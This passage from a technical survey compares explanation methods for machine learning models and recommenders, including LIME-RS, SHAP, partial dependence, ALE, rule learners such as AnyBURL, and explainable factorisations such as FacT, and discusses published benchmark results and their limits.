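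They also checked whether Y was more likely when the supposed cause was in a history than when it was not, and between 90% and 99% of the explanations passed. This is better evidence because it comes from running the recommender on changed inputs. But they used the same altered histories to find the causes and to check them, and a fresh set would have made a stronger test. Any positive difference was also enough to pass. By the bound they cite, 500 histories are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.1 with at least 95% confidence, so a small difference could be noise.

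### Tests of LIME and its rivals

LIME-RS adapts LIME to recommendation. One version fits a linear surrogate to the scores of other films and reports which genres matter. It uses real films, which avoids impossible cases such as *The Matrix* as a Western, and it samples popular films more often.

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, ran LIME-RS ten times on each user's top recommendation, with different random samples each time. They used three film datasets and two recommenders that rely on genres. The top genre in the explanation was fairly stable, with the most common one ranking first in 88% to 97% of runs. For one of the recommenders, agreement on the fifth genre was only 56% to 58%.

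A stable explanation could still be wrong about the film. On the larger MovieLens dataset, one recommender's explanations agreed on the top genre in 89% of runs, but in 54% of explanations that genre did not belong to the film. Across all the combinations tested, this share ranged from 10% to 54%. Such an explanation might still describe the user's general taste, since the surrogate learns from many films, but it would make no sense when shown with this film. Anelli and colleagues did not test a factorisation, and both recommenders they tested produced much less accurate lists than simply recommending the most popular films. The explainer may therefore have had little personal taste to find.

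*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) tests explainers on matrix factorisation. The explainers identify items in the user's history that supposedly led to the top recommendation. The researchers delete these items, rerun the factorisation, and check whether the recommendation stays near the top. The table gives the share of recommendations that stayed in the top five after the researchers deleted the four items the explainer ranked highest.

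| Explainer | MovieLens | Yahoo! Music |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, in an approximate version | 99.4% | 75.4% |
| LIME-RS | 94.8% | 62.2% |
| Most similar items in the user's history | 94.5% | 58.6% |
| Influence functions | 91.6% | 49.2% |
| SPINRec | 91.1% | 45.8% |

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if the training data had been different. SPINRec, a new method by Barkan and colleagues, adds up gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, but starts from other real users' histories instead of an empty history. It samples several starting points and keeps the explanation that scores best on a fidelity test. This selection gives SPINRec an advantage in the comparison, though a recommender could legitimately run the same test before showing an explanation.

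LIME-RS did no better here than naming the watched items most similar to the recommended one, which requires no surrogate model. This is a poor result for a method meant to imitate the model it explains. However, the ranking of the two methods depends on the model. When Barkan and colleagues explained a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, LIME-RS clearly beat the similarity method on Yahoo! Music.

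In the MovieLens column, the four named films were almost enough to produce a recommendation but rarely necessary for it, a problem that a better explainer may not solve. Even with SPINRec, deleting them left 91% of recommendations in the top five and reduced the factorisation's score by only about 6% on average. When Barkan and colleagues kept those four films and deleted everything else, the score was still 88% of the original. Users in this dataset have rated well over 100 films on average, and many of those films probably support the same recommendation. "Because you watched these four" is therefore a reasonable summary of the evidence but a bad guide to what would happen without them. The 88% should be read with some caution, because even the four films that SHAP named produced 68% of the original score.

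Salmeron and Arévalo (2026), in *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems*, delete much larger pieces of the data. They group similar users and similar items, remove the block of interactions between one group of users and one group of items, and retrain the recommender. They tested this on a matrix factorisation and a neural recommender, and found that top-ranked recommendations often depend more on particular blocks than lower-ranked ones do. Removing some blocks improved the recommendations. The method avoids the errors of a surrogate, but every deletion produces a new model, so it explains how the data shape the recommender, not how one finished model responds to one user. The explanations also depend on how the algorithm divides the data into blocks.

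## How much of a model can be rebuilt from its explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to make predictions with it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone who has only the explanation should be able to roughly predict the model's output for a new case. They turn each explanation into a simple predictor and measure how closely it matches the model on held-out data. This tests how useful an explanation is on average, whereas Günther and colleagues asked what a person can conclude from one with certainty.

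### From an explanation to a prediction

The predictor is an additive model whose curves come from the explanation:

g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ).

Selbæk and Hammer fit only the constant. A flexible program trained on the curves might learn interactions missing from the explanation, and the score would then partly measure the program.

Two of the four methods they test already produce curves. The first, partial dependence, finds the height of the curve for age at 40 by setting everyone's age to 40, leaving their other features unchanged, running the model on everyone and averaging the outputs. Subtracting the overall average centres the curve on zero.

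This can go wrong when features are correlated. If a lender's data include age and years in work, the calculation for age 20 includes people with 30 years of work behind them. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid the problem:

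1. Divide the range of ages into narrow intervals.
2. For each interval, take only the people whose age falls inside it. Run the model on each of them at the lower and upper ends of the interval, and average the change in output.
3. Add up these average changes, starting from the youngest interval.

Averaging the outputs for people who really are 20 would be simpler, but it would mix the effect of age with the effect of a short working life.

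SHAP and LIME explain single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer have to convert the explanations into curves. For each feature, they sort the explained cases by the feature's value, divide them into 20 groups of about equal size, and average the attributions in each group. LIME produces slopes, so they first multiply each slope by the distance between the case's value and the feature's average.

They warn against a more obvious conversion for SHAP, averaging the SHAP totals of the most similar training cases. Local accuracy fixes each total regardless of how SHAP divides it among the features, so made-up SHAP values with the right totals would score as well as real ones.

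### The best sum of curves

If the features are independent, no sum of one-feature curves is closer to the model, in average squared error, than the sum of its partial dependence curves. The result is not new. Hegland and Pestov, in *Additive models in high dimensions*, had already noted that this kind of approximation is optimal for independent variables but not necessarily for dependent ones. The proof goes roughly as follows:

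1. With independent features, people who are 40 have the same mix of other features as everyone else. Setting everyone's age to 40 therefore gives the same average output as looking only at people who are 40.
2. Subtract the overall average and all the centred curves from the model's output, and call the remainder r. At any value of any single feature, r averages zero.
3. It follows that r is uncorrelated with every function of one feature, and with every sum of such functions.
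4. Any other sum of curves differs from this one by some amount d. Its average squared error is the average of r² plus the average of d², which cannot be smaller than the average of r² alone.

The remainder r consists entirely of interactions. Take two independent features that are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model

f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

With x₁ fixed, x₂ averages zero, so the partial dependence curve for x₁ is 2x₁. Likewise, the curve for x₂ is x₂.

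| x₁ | x₂ | Model's output | Sum of curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The variance of the model's output is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, with one part for each term. The curves miss the product term, so they are off by 1 in every row and recover 5/6 of the variance. Raising x₂ from −1 to +1 adds 4 to the output when x₁ is +1 and nothing when x₁ is −1, but the curve for x₂ shows a rise of 2 in both cases.

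SHAP gives the same curves here. For a single case, it splits the product equally between the two features, so x₂ = +1 gets 1.5 when x₁ is +1 and 0.5 when x₁ is −1. Averaging these values gives 1, which removes the interaction from the curve.

### What the four explanations recovered

Selbæk and Hammer trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine quality, spam and wind speed, and 9 synthetic ones. They repeated this on 20 random splits into training and held-out data. The table shows how well the predictors matched the models on the real datasets. The predictors in the last column also scale each curve by its own multiplier, fitted by regression.

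| Explanation | R² against the model, curves simply added | R² with a multiplier for each curve |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP did best, and beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. But an R² of 0.798 means a typical error of about 45% of the standard deviation of the model's outputs (√0.202 ≈ 0.45), which is large for someone trying to understand one particular score.

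The multipliers remove most of the differences. SHAP's lead over partial dependence shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018, so the partial dependence curves mostly had the right shape but the wrong scale. LIME gains the most because it penalises large slopes, which makes its curves too flat.

To check their method for making curves, Selbæk and Hammer also applied it to the models' own predictions, without any explanation. For each feature, they averaged the predictions in each of the 20 groups. With multipliers, these curves reached an R² of about 0.781. SHAP, ALE and partial dependence scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher, so they add only a little information beyond the averaged predictions. LIME scored lower than the averaged predictions.

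### When features are correlated

SHAP scored lower than partial dependence on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. This fits the theorem, and Selbæk and Hammer conclude that SHAP's lead on real data is entirely due to dependence between features.

An extreme example shows how dependence could have this effect. Suppose a model multiplies x₁ by x₂, and in the data the two are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output is then x₁² for every real case. Partial dependence combines each value of x₁ with every x₂ in the data, and these average zero, so both curves are flat and R² is 0. ALE uses only cases where x₂ is close to x₁. Each of its curves is x²/2, apart from a constant, and together they reproduce the output perfectly, as do SHAP's curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes the same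 effect, in which an interaction shows up partly as a quadratic curve for each feature.

An explanation with a perfect score can still mislead someone who wants to change one feature. The ALE curve for x₁ has the same height at 0.5 and −0.5, but changing x₁ from 0.5 to −0.5 while x₂ stays at 0.5 would lower the model's output from 0.25 to −0.25. The test measures how well an explanation predicts cases like those in the data, and a change that breaks the usual link between features produces a case unlike them.

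Simulations support the worry about partial dependence. In *midr*, Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) trained 50 neural networks on data with two strongly correlated features. The ALE curves stayed close to the true effects, but the partial dependence curves deviated from them because the networks behaved unpredictably where there were no data.

But dependence probably doesn't fully explain SHAP's lead. If it did, ALE should also have beaten partial dependence on the real datasets, but the two were too close to separate. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE handles interactions badly, which would cancel its advantage, but they did not test this. The ranking also varies between studies. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar comparison on five datasets. SHAP curves matched the network much better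 than partial dependence on one dataset, clearly worse on another, and about equally well on the other three. The study averaged SHAP values at each separate feature value instead of in groups, which may have made its SHAP curves noisier.

Selbæk and Hammer also understate how much correlation matters when curves are simply added. Using synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3, they estimate that leaving out multipliers lowers R² by 1% to 2% for typical tables. On their real datasets, multipliers raised the score for partial dependence by about 15%, from 0.702 to 0.805. The gain also depends on the model. At a correlation of 0.85, multipliers improved the score by 59% for neural networks and 4% for random forests, probably because a forest's outputs stay within the range it learned, while a network can produce extreme values for unrealistic cases.

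They left out one real dataset, magic_telescope, because partial dependence failed so badly for a support vector machine that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that it was also the clearest real example of the failure their theory describes. Tan and colleagues kept the dataset. Their network had an AUC of 0.941 on it, compared with 0.908 for the best additive model they trained to imitate the network, 0.890 for SHAP curves and 0.828 for partial dependence. Leaving the dataset out probably makes explanations, especially partial dependence, look somewhat better than they are.

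### Can quality scores detect a ruined explanation?

A score for explanations should at least be higher for a good explanation than for a damaged copy of it. Selbæk and Hammer damaged their curves by adding noise or by shuffling each curve's heights, so that the height for age 20 might end up at age 60. Shuffling reduced the R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to −0.654 and that of SHAP from 0.798 to −0.416. A negative R² means that the curves predict the model's output less accurately than always guessing its average would.

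They then compared their test with five established scores. The table shows how often each one ranked the original above the damaged copy. Guessing would give 50%. The last column averages over three levels of noise and the shuffled version.

| Score | What it measures | Mild noise | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions match the change in output when groups of features are set to their averages | 94% | 100% | 98% |
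| Prediction test | R² against the model | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | The error in predicting how small random changes to the input affect the output | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | How unequal the attributions are | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | How widely the explanation spreads importance over features | 34% | 28% | 32% |

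The prediction test did about as well as the best established score. Infidelity usually rated the shuffled explanation above the original. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because infidelity depends mostly on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity rated the shuffled one higher about two times in three. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, and anyone who uses them to choose between explanations will often choose the worse one.

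The max-sensitivity results are less reassuring than they look because the metric rewards stability. It detects noise and shuffling because both make curves jagged. It would miss a smooth curve turned upside down, which would be just as stable as the original but completely wrong. Selbæk and Hammer also point out that they damaged curves, which their own test uses directly, so a different kind of damage might change the ranking.

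### Two readings of a small gap

The same predictors can be scored against the true outcomes. On the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the four black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917. An additive model trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.900, and the predictor made from SHAP curves reached 0.895. A plain linear model reached 0.883, higher than the predictors made from ALE or LIME curves.

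Selbæk and Hammer think these figures favour post hoc explanation. A developer who keeps the black box keeps its extra accuracy, and the SHAP curves predict almost as well as the additive model, so in their view the developer "gives up little of what the interpretable model would have shown". They add that the figures do not settle the wider debate, which also concerns, for example, whether people can contest a decision.

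The opposing reading is that the explanation leaves out the part of the black box that was the reason for choosing it. A black box can beat a well-fitted additive model largely because it can use interactions, which one-feature curves cannot show. The curves cover only the part that an additive model could have matched. In the example with the product term, an additive model trained on plenty of data would learn 2x₁ + x₂. Its curves would be identical to the black box's partial dependence curves, so nobody could tell from the curves which model was in use.

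Selbæk and Hammer accept the premise, since they attribute the remaining gap to interactions. This attribution may be slightly too strong, because an additive model built from smooth curves can also miss sudden jumps that a decision tree would find. The average over four black boxes also understates what a developer would get by choosing the best one.

The opposing reading seems stronger when people have to account for individual decisions. The curves of an additive model describe every one of its predictions exactly, while SHAP curves leave about a fifth of the variance in the black box's outputs unexplained. The authors' reading is reasonable for someone who wants a rough picture of which features matter and in which direction. But a small gap in accuracy supports both readings, since switching to the additive model then sacrifices little accuracy. If the gap were large, switching would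 sacrifice more, and one-feature curves would probably also leave out more of what the black box does.

### Curves for two features

The obvious remedy is to show interactions too. Partial dependence and ALE can both plot a surface for a pair of features. In the ±1 example, a single surface for x₁ and x₂ would recover the missing sixth of the variance.

Tan and colleagues give a real example from bicycle hire data. On working days, demand peaks from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening, while on weekends it peaks in the middle of the day. A single curve for the hour has to average the two patterns. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, a later version of this work, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) report how much pairs helped when they trained additive surrogates to imitate neural networks. On the bicycle data, adding pairs reduced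 the surrogate's error against the true outcomes from 0.98 to 0.60, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to the network's 0.38. On loan data, pairs closed half the gap. On two medical and credit datasets there was no gap to close, and on the telescope data pairs did not help even though the network performed much better.

Asashiba and colleagues had more success on synthetic data with ten independent features. Their method finds the sum of one-feature curves and two-feature surfaces that best fits the black box. On new cases, it left only 0.5% of the variation in a neural network's outputs unexplained. The test was favourable because the data contained just one interaction, between two features. Some models have no useful summary of this kind. For example, if a model multiplies ten independent features that are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, every curve and surface is flat.

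An explanation that includes pairs of features is also harder to read. Ten features make 45 pairs, each with its own surface, and the 57 features in the spam dataset make 1,596. Most of these surfaces would be nearly flat, but somebody would have to choose which to keep, and Selbæk and Hammer point out that this would bring back the fitting their test was designed to avoid. Including pairs would also change the comparison with interpretable models, because developers can train an additive model that includes them too. If people are willing to read surfaces in an explanation, the black box has to beat that model, not just one made of single curves.

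## Rules against matrix factorisation on held-out data

Peake and Wang used rules to explain a matrix factorisation, as did Sánchez and colleagues. If rules learned directly from the data predict held-out data about as well as the factorisation, they can replace it.

### Counting rules from sessions

In *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms*, Ludewig and Jannach (2018) compared such rules with several factorisation methods on data from shops, news sites and music services. The data are divided into sessions, most of which are single visits, and the task is to predict which item the visitor will open or play next. Many visitors are new or not logged in, so the recommender knows only what they have done during the current visit.

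The rules use only the latest item in the session, here called A. Ludewig and Jannach count them in three ways:

- Association rules count how often each other item appeared in the same past session as A, in any order.
- Markov chains count only items that came immediately after A.
- Sequential rules count every item that came after A, but divide by the number of steps, so an item two steps later counts half.

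Suppose the past sessions are A–B–C, A–C and C–A–B. C appears with A in three sessions and B in two, so association rules recommend C first. The Markov chain gives B 2 and C 1. Sequential rules give B 2 and C 1.5, because C came right after A once and two steps later once. Each method then divides its counts by a total for A, which leaves the order unchanged. The result resembles confidence, so unlike lift, it does not correct for an item's general popularity.

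Ordinary matrix factorisation needs a user vector, which a new visitor doesn't have. Ludewig and Jannach therefore treated every past session as a separate user, and gave each new visitor the average vector of the items in the session so far. They did the same for FPMC, which adds dot products between items to represent which items tend to follow which. FISM needs no user vector, because it sums the dot products between the candidate item and every item in the session. FOSSIL combines this sum with a term for the latest item. Ludewig and Jannach also designed SMF, a factorisation for sessions that learns how to convert a session into a vector.

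They divided each dated log into five equal periods. Within each period they trained every method on the earlier days and tested it on the day or days that followed, then averaged the five results. For one shop they used 30 days for training and one for testing, and for listening logs 90 and five. Two collections of playlists had no dates, so they split those at random. In each test session they revealed one item at a time and asked each method for 20 suggestions for the next. Using several periods mattered for the news data, where the ranking of the methods changed drastically from one test day to another.

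The table gives the hit rate, followed by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is also higher when a method places the right item nearer the top. The last column shows whichever of the four older factorisations had the highest hit rate.

| Data | Sequential rules | SMF | Best older factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC15 (shop) | 65.3% / 0.304 | 66.6% / 0.302 | 36.3% / 0.201 |
| Tmall (shop) | 24.2% / 0.128 | 26.1% / 0.121 | 20.4% / 0.159 |
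| RetailRocket (shop) | 41.9% / 0.245 | 45.9% / 0.225 | 35.7% / 0.303 |
| Zalando (shop) | 48.3% / 0.304 | 44.7% / 0.267 | 16.2% / 0.104 |
| NowPlaying (music) | 20.3% / 0.105 | 18.3% / 0.088 | 6.2% / 0.039 |
| 30Music (music) | 33.2% / 0.238 | 28.4% / 0.178 | 5.8% / 0.043 |
| 8tracks (playlists) | 1.7% / 0.006 | 2.3% / 0.006 | 0.04% / 0.000 |
| Art of the Mix (playlists) | 2.0% / 0.008 | 3.0% / 0.011 | 0.3% / 0.001 |
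| CLEF (news) | 67.2% / 0.223 | 70.6% / 0.234 | 59.8% / 0.171 |

The older factorisations had lower hit rates than the rules on every dataset, often by a wide margin. Ludewig and Jannach attribute this to the methods' design, which mostly assumes users with long histories. Tuning may also have contributed, since the paper lists the chosen settings for SMF, a neural network and the neighbour methods, but not for the older factorisations. Ordinary factorisation still had a higher MRR than the rules on two of the shops. On RetailRocket, its top suggestion was right 26.7% of the time, against 17.6% for sequential rules.

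SMF is the fairer comparison because it was built for this task. It had the higher hit rate on six of the nine datasets, while sequential rules had the higher MRR on six, so the rules lost little or no accuracy overall. Counting the rules on the largest log took less than three minutes, whereas training the factorisations took six to eight hours. Sequential rules also suggested less popular songs than SMF did on all four music datasets, so they were not simply recommending the most popular songs.

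The rules were less accurate than a third kind of method, which finds past sessions similar to the whole current session and recommends items from them. On RetailRocket the best of these nearest-neighbour methods had a hit rate of 59.1%, 17 points above sequential rules, and on Tmall the gap was 16 points. Using only rules would therefore sacrifice a good deal of accuracy on these datasets. But recommendations based on similar sessions are also fairly easy to explain, so these results hardly support using black boxes.

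### Visitors with longer histories

Later comparisons of session recommenders mostly turned to neural networks. In *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms*, Ludewig, Mauro and colleagues (2019) left out the factorisations because the earlier results showed them to be competitive in only a few special cases. They tested six recent neural networks against simpler methods, including association and sequential rules. In most of their experiments, a simpler method, usually a nearest-neighbour one, beat all the networks.

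Maher, Ngoy and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Approaches for Session-based Recommendation in E-Commerce*, compared methods including rule mining and matrix factorisation on data from four shops. Neural networks and session-based nearest-neighbour methods beat the others in most scenarios, but they did worse in long sessions where visitors' interests drifted and when there was little data about some items. Maher and colleagues suggest combining methods according to the characteristics of the data, and they trained a readable decision tree to recommend which method to use.

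None of this shows how rules would compare with factorisation for a viewer who has rated 200 films. A rule based on the latest film gives the same suggestions to everyone who has just watched it, while a user vector can reflect the whole history. Adding up the rules for all 200 films would also use the whole history. The sum has almost the same form as FISM, but with a count for each pair of films instead of a dot product.

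The difference between a count and a dot product matters most when data are sparse. The 8tracks data contain about 376,000 songs, which form more than 100 billion ordered pairs, but each training period has only about 1.5 million entries, so almost every pair has a count of zero. A dot product can still give two songs a high score if both often appear alongside the same other songs, which is a good reason to expect factorisation to do better with long histories and many rare items. However, the older factorisations scored poorly on 8tracks, so factorisation doesn't always have this advantage.

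### Learning rules for a knowledge base

Rules for a knowledge base can have several conditions and can combine different relations. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe AnyBURL, a program that learns them from the known facts:

1. Pick a known fact, such as "Ed speaks Dutch".
2. Walk at random through connected facts. One walk might pass through "Ed lives in the Netherlands" and "the language of the Netherlands is Dutch".
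3. Replace the names with variables, which gives the rule "X speaks Y if X lives in A and the language of A is Y".
4. Calculate the rule's confidence, which is how often the conclusion is a known fact when the conditions hold.

AnyBURL also keeps rules about particular entities, such as "X speaks French if X lives in France". These can help even when there is a general rule that people speak the official language of the country they live in. The general rule can't be applied to France if the knowledge base doesn't record France's official language, which it might not. The general rule's confidence is also roughly an average over many countries, so it can be wrong for any one of them.

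A rule can look reliable only because two of its variables stand for the same entity. One example is "X is married to Y if X and B are sons of the same parent and B's spouse is Y". Brothers rarely share a wife, so this rule should have very low confidence. But if the program lets X and B be the same man, the rule is correct whenever it concludes that he is married to the spouse already given in its conditions. AnyBURL avoids this by requiring different variables to stand for different entities.

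The main rival is tensor factorisation, which extends matrix factorisation from a table to a three-dimensional block with a cell for every combination of subject, relation and object. Each entity and each relation gets a vector. In the simplest version, the model scores a combination by multiplying its three vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Swapping the subject and object does not change this score, so "Anna is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Anna's mother" would be equally likely under the model.

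ComplEx, a widely used tensor factorisation, solves the problem with complex numbers. It uses the complex conjugate of the object's vector and keeps the real part of the total. If Anna's vector is 1, Ben's is i and the relation's is i, the first fact scores 1 × i × (−i) = 1, while the reverse scores i × i × 1 = −1. The model can now distinguish mother from son, but the vectors are no easier to interpret.

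### AnyBURL against ComplEx

*Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for both methods on two standard test sets. FB15k-237 contains facts from Freebase, and WN18RR contains relations between words from the dictionary-like database WordNet. Each test question leaves out the object of a true fact, as in "Anna works for whom?", and the model ranks the possible answers.

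| Model | FB15k-237: right answer first | In top ten | MRR | WN18RR: right answer first | In top ten | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 35.4% | 61.1% | 0.432 | 49.0% | 60.9% | 0.527 |
| AnyBURL, general rules only | 29.2% | 53.9% | 0.362 | 44.5% | 56.0% | 0.482 |
| ComplEx | 34.6% | 63.9% | 0.445 | 45.5% | 56.5% | 0.494 |

AnyBURL was better on WN18RR by every measure. On FB15k-237 it put the right answer first slightly more often, but ComplEx had the better MRR and found more answers in the top ten. RESCAL, an older tensor factorisation, did a little better still, with an MRR of 0.452. These gaps are small and do not consistently favour the factorisations.

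However, AnyBURL needs its rules about particular entities to keep up with matrix factorisation. With only general rules, it was clearly less accurate than ComplEx on FB15k-237 and slightly less accurate on WN18RR. A person could learn most about a subject from the general rules, so the more informative version of the model is less accurate.

Older versions of both test sets would have inflated the rules' scores because they contained many pairs of relations that express the same fact in reverse, such as "X is a kind of Y" and "Y includes X". If one fact of such a pair was in the training data and the other in the test data, a rule with a single condition could derive the test fact from the training fact. Such pairs were removed from FB15k-237 and WN18RR, so AnyBURL's scores on these versions are better evidence that rules can find less obvious patterns.

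Combining rules with learned vectors does not always beat using either alone. pLogicNet, which combines them, had an MRR of 0.429 on FB15k-237 in the same comparison, slightly below both AnyBURL and ComplEx. Other combinations may well do better.

Accuracy also depends on how a program finds its rules. Neural LP, which learns rules by adjusting the weights of a neural model, had an MRR of only 0.227 on FB15k-237. *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that rules extracted from such models may predict different facts from the models, and less accurately.

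### Can anyone read five million rules?

Several rules often predict the same fact, so a rule-based system has to combine their confidences into one score. In an example from Betz and colleagues, three rules predict that Anna works for Google. She was an intern there (confidence 0.64), she went to a university in the same place (0.44), and she went to a university that cooperates with the company (0.41).

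The simplest method takes the highest confidence, 0.64. Another, called noisy-or, treats the rules as independent pieces of evidence and gives

1 − (1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.44) × (1 − 0.41) = 0.88.

This can exaggerate, because universities often cooperate with nearby companies, so the last two rules partly overlap. A compromise applies the same formula to only the five rules with the highest confidence. Betz and colleagues tested these methods on AnyBURL's rules, along with SAFRAN, a method that learns to group similar rules. Their questions ask for either the subject or the object of a fact, so the scores are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

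| How the system combines rules | MRR on FB15k-237 | MRR on WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 0.321 | 0.482 |
| Noisy-or, all rules | 0.333 | 0.446 |
| Noisy-or, five most confident rules | 0.347 | 0.499 |
| SAFRAN | 0.357 | 0.502 |

The method with the simplest explanation is somewhat less accurate here. When the system uses the highest confidence, a single rule accounts for the whole score. A reader can work out that without the internship, Anna's score would fall to 0.44, the confidence of the next rule. With five rules, the explanation is longer but still manageable, and the accuracy is close to SAFRAN's. The five-rule method took a minute and a half on FB15k-237, compared with about 24 hours for SAFRAN.

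The whole model is much harder to read than the rules behind a single prediction. AnyBURL learned about 5.1 million rules for FB15k-237 and 97,000 for WN18RR. At five seconds a rule, the larger set would take more than nine months of continuous reading. In Lipton's terms, a person can simulate one prediction once a program has found the relevant rules, but not the search through millions of others. Nobody could check by reading that the larger set contains no objectionable rule, although it would be easy to search for rules that mention, say, religion.

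So AnyBURL is interpretable by design in a narrower sense than the three-rule list for predicting arrests. It still has an advantage over rules extracted from a factorisation, because an auditor can delete a bad rule and know the system will no longer use it.

Applying so many rules can be slow. In *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023), AnyBURL placed about as many right answers in the top ten as DistMult, a simpler relative of ComplEx. It learned nearly all the rules it needed in 200 seconds, but took up to 12 hours on 76 processors to make the predictions. Allowing one more condition per rule required a prohibitive amount of time and memory.

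### Factorisations designed to be explained

A developer who wants to keep the factorisation can instead restrict its vectors so that they are easier to explain. Abdollahi and Nasraoui (2016), in *Explainable Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, want to be able to say how many similar users rated a recommended film. For each user and film, let W be the share of the user's ten nearest neighbours who rated the film. If p is the user's vector and q the film's, training minimises the sum over known ratings of

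(rating − p·q)² + (β/2)(|p|² + |q|²) + (λ/2) W |p − q|².

The last term is new, and λ sets its strength. Since |p − q|² equals |p|² + |q|² − 2p·q, reducing it tends to raise the dot product and so the predicted rating. The term therefore favours films that many neighbours have rated, whether or not those neighbours liked them. This helps explain the bias towards popular films that Coba and colleagues found.

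On 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens website, accuracy hardly changed as Abdollahi and Nasraoui increased λ. The typical error stayed between 1.32 and 1.40 stars, and nDCG, their ranking measure, stayed between 0.35 and 0.37. On nDCG, a perfect ordering scores 1, and a relevant film counts twice as much in first place as in third.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Abdollahi and Nasraoui count a film as explainable if at least one of the ten neighbours rated it, so 99.3% of recommendations were explainable before they added the new term. The term could add almost no explainability, so the experiment could hardly reveal a loss of accuracy from adding it. The factorisation was also poor, since predicting the average rating for every film in this dataset gives an error of only about 1.1 stars. The prediction still comes from the dot product, so "six of ten similar users rated this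 film" only partly explains it.

Aleksandrova, Boyer and colleagues, in *What about Interpreting Features in Matrix Factorization-based Recommender Systems as Users?*, change what the entries of the vectors mean. They start with a factorisation that has no negative numbers and look for a real user to represent each entry:

1. Scale every user's vector to length one.
2. For each entry, find the user whose vector is closest to having a 1 there and 0 everywhere else.
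3. Replace that user's vector with exactly this pattern, and undo the scaling.

Every other user is now a weighted combination of these representative users. Suppose there are two, Ann and Ben, and another user's weights are 0.7 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben. If the model predicts that Ann will give an item 4 stars and Ben will give it 5, it predicts 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.8 stars for this user. The model actually makes its predictions this way, and the calculation is easy to follow.

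Aleksandrova and colleagues measured the change in error on 30 random samples of the MovieLens data. With ten representative users, the error rose by 0.05% on average. The largest rise was 6.64%, with 20 representative users, and in some runs the error fell. They did not retrain the film vectors after changing the users' vectors, though doing so might have reduced the error. This is a better result than Abdollahi and Nasraoui's because the constraint changes what the numbers mean. But "you are mostly like Ann" helps only someone who knows Ann's taste, so a real service would have to describe her, perhaps by listing her favourite films.

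In *NEAR*, Ouyang and Lawlor (2019) train a factorised recommender and its explanations together, and report "only a small sacrifice in recommendation accuracy".

### Tying the vectors to rules

FacT, by Tao and colleagues, combines a factorisation with decision trees. It first extracts features from written reviews, such as "burger" or "cleanliness", and records how often each user mentions them and whether reviewers praise or criticise them in each item. Training then goes as follows:

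1. Run an ordinary factorisation to get starting vectors for the items.
2. Build a tree of users. Each split divides users into those who mention a feature often, those who mention it less, and those who never mention it. The program tries the possible features and thresholds, and keeps the split that gives the best recommendations when everyone in a group shares a vector.
3. Build a tree of items in the same way, using the new user vectors.
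4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop improving.

The program explains a recommendation by finding features on both the user's path and the item's path. For example, the explanation might be that the user likes burgers and the restaurant serves them.

Tao and colleagues tested FacT on Amazon reviews of phones and accessories and Yelp reviews of restaurants. Its nDCG for the top ten recommendations was 0.148 on Amazon and 0.150 on Yelp, compared with 0.119 and 0.127 for a matrix factorisation trained to rank items. The more explainable model was clearly more accurate, but it also used the reviews, which the plain factorisation did not. The best competitor that did use them scored 0.135 and 0.138, so FacT's lead over a comparable method was about 9%.

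FacT's accuracy depends partly on how its vectors are built. Each group's vector is its parent group's vector plus a correction, and each user and item can receive a further correction at the end. When Tao and colleagues switched off the inheritance from parent groups, nDCG for the top 50 fell from 0.237 to 0.189 on Amazon and from 0.248 to 0.199 on Yelp, which is worse than the plain factorisation. The individual corrections also weaken the claim that the rules guarantee faithful explanations, because two people can follow the same path through the tree and still get different recommendations for reasons that the rules cannot explain.

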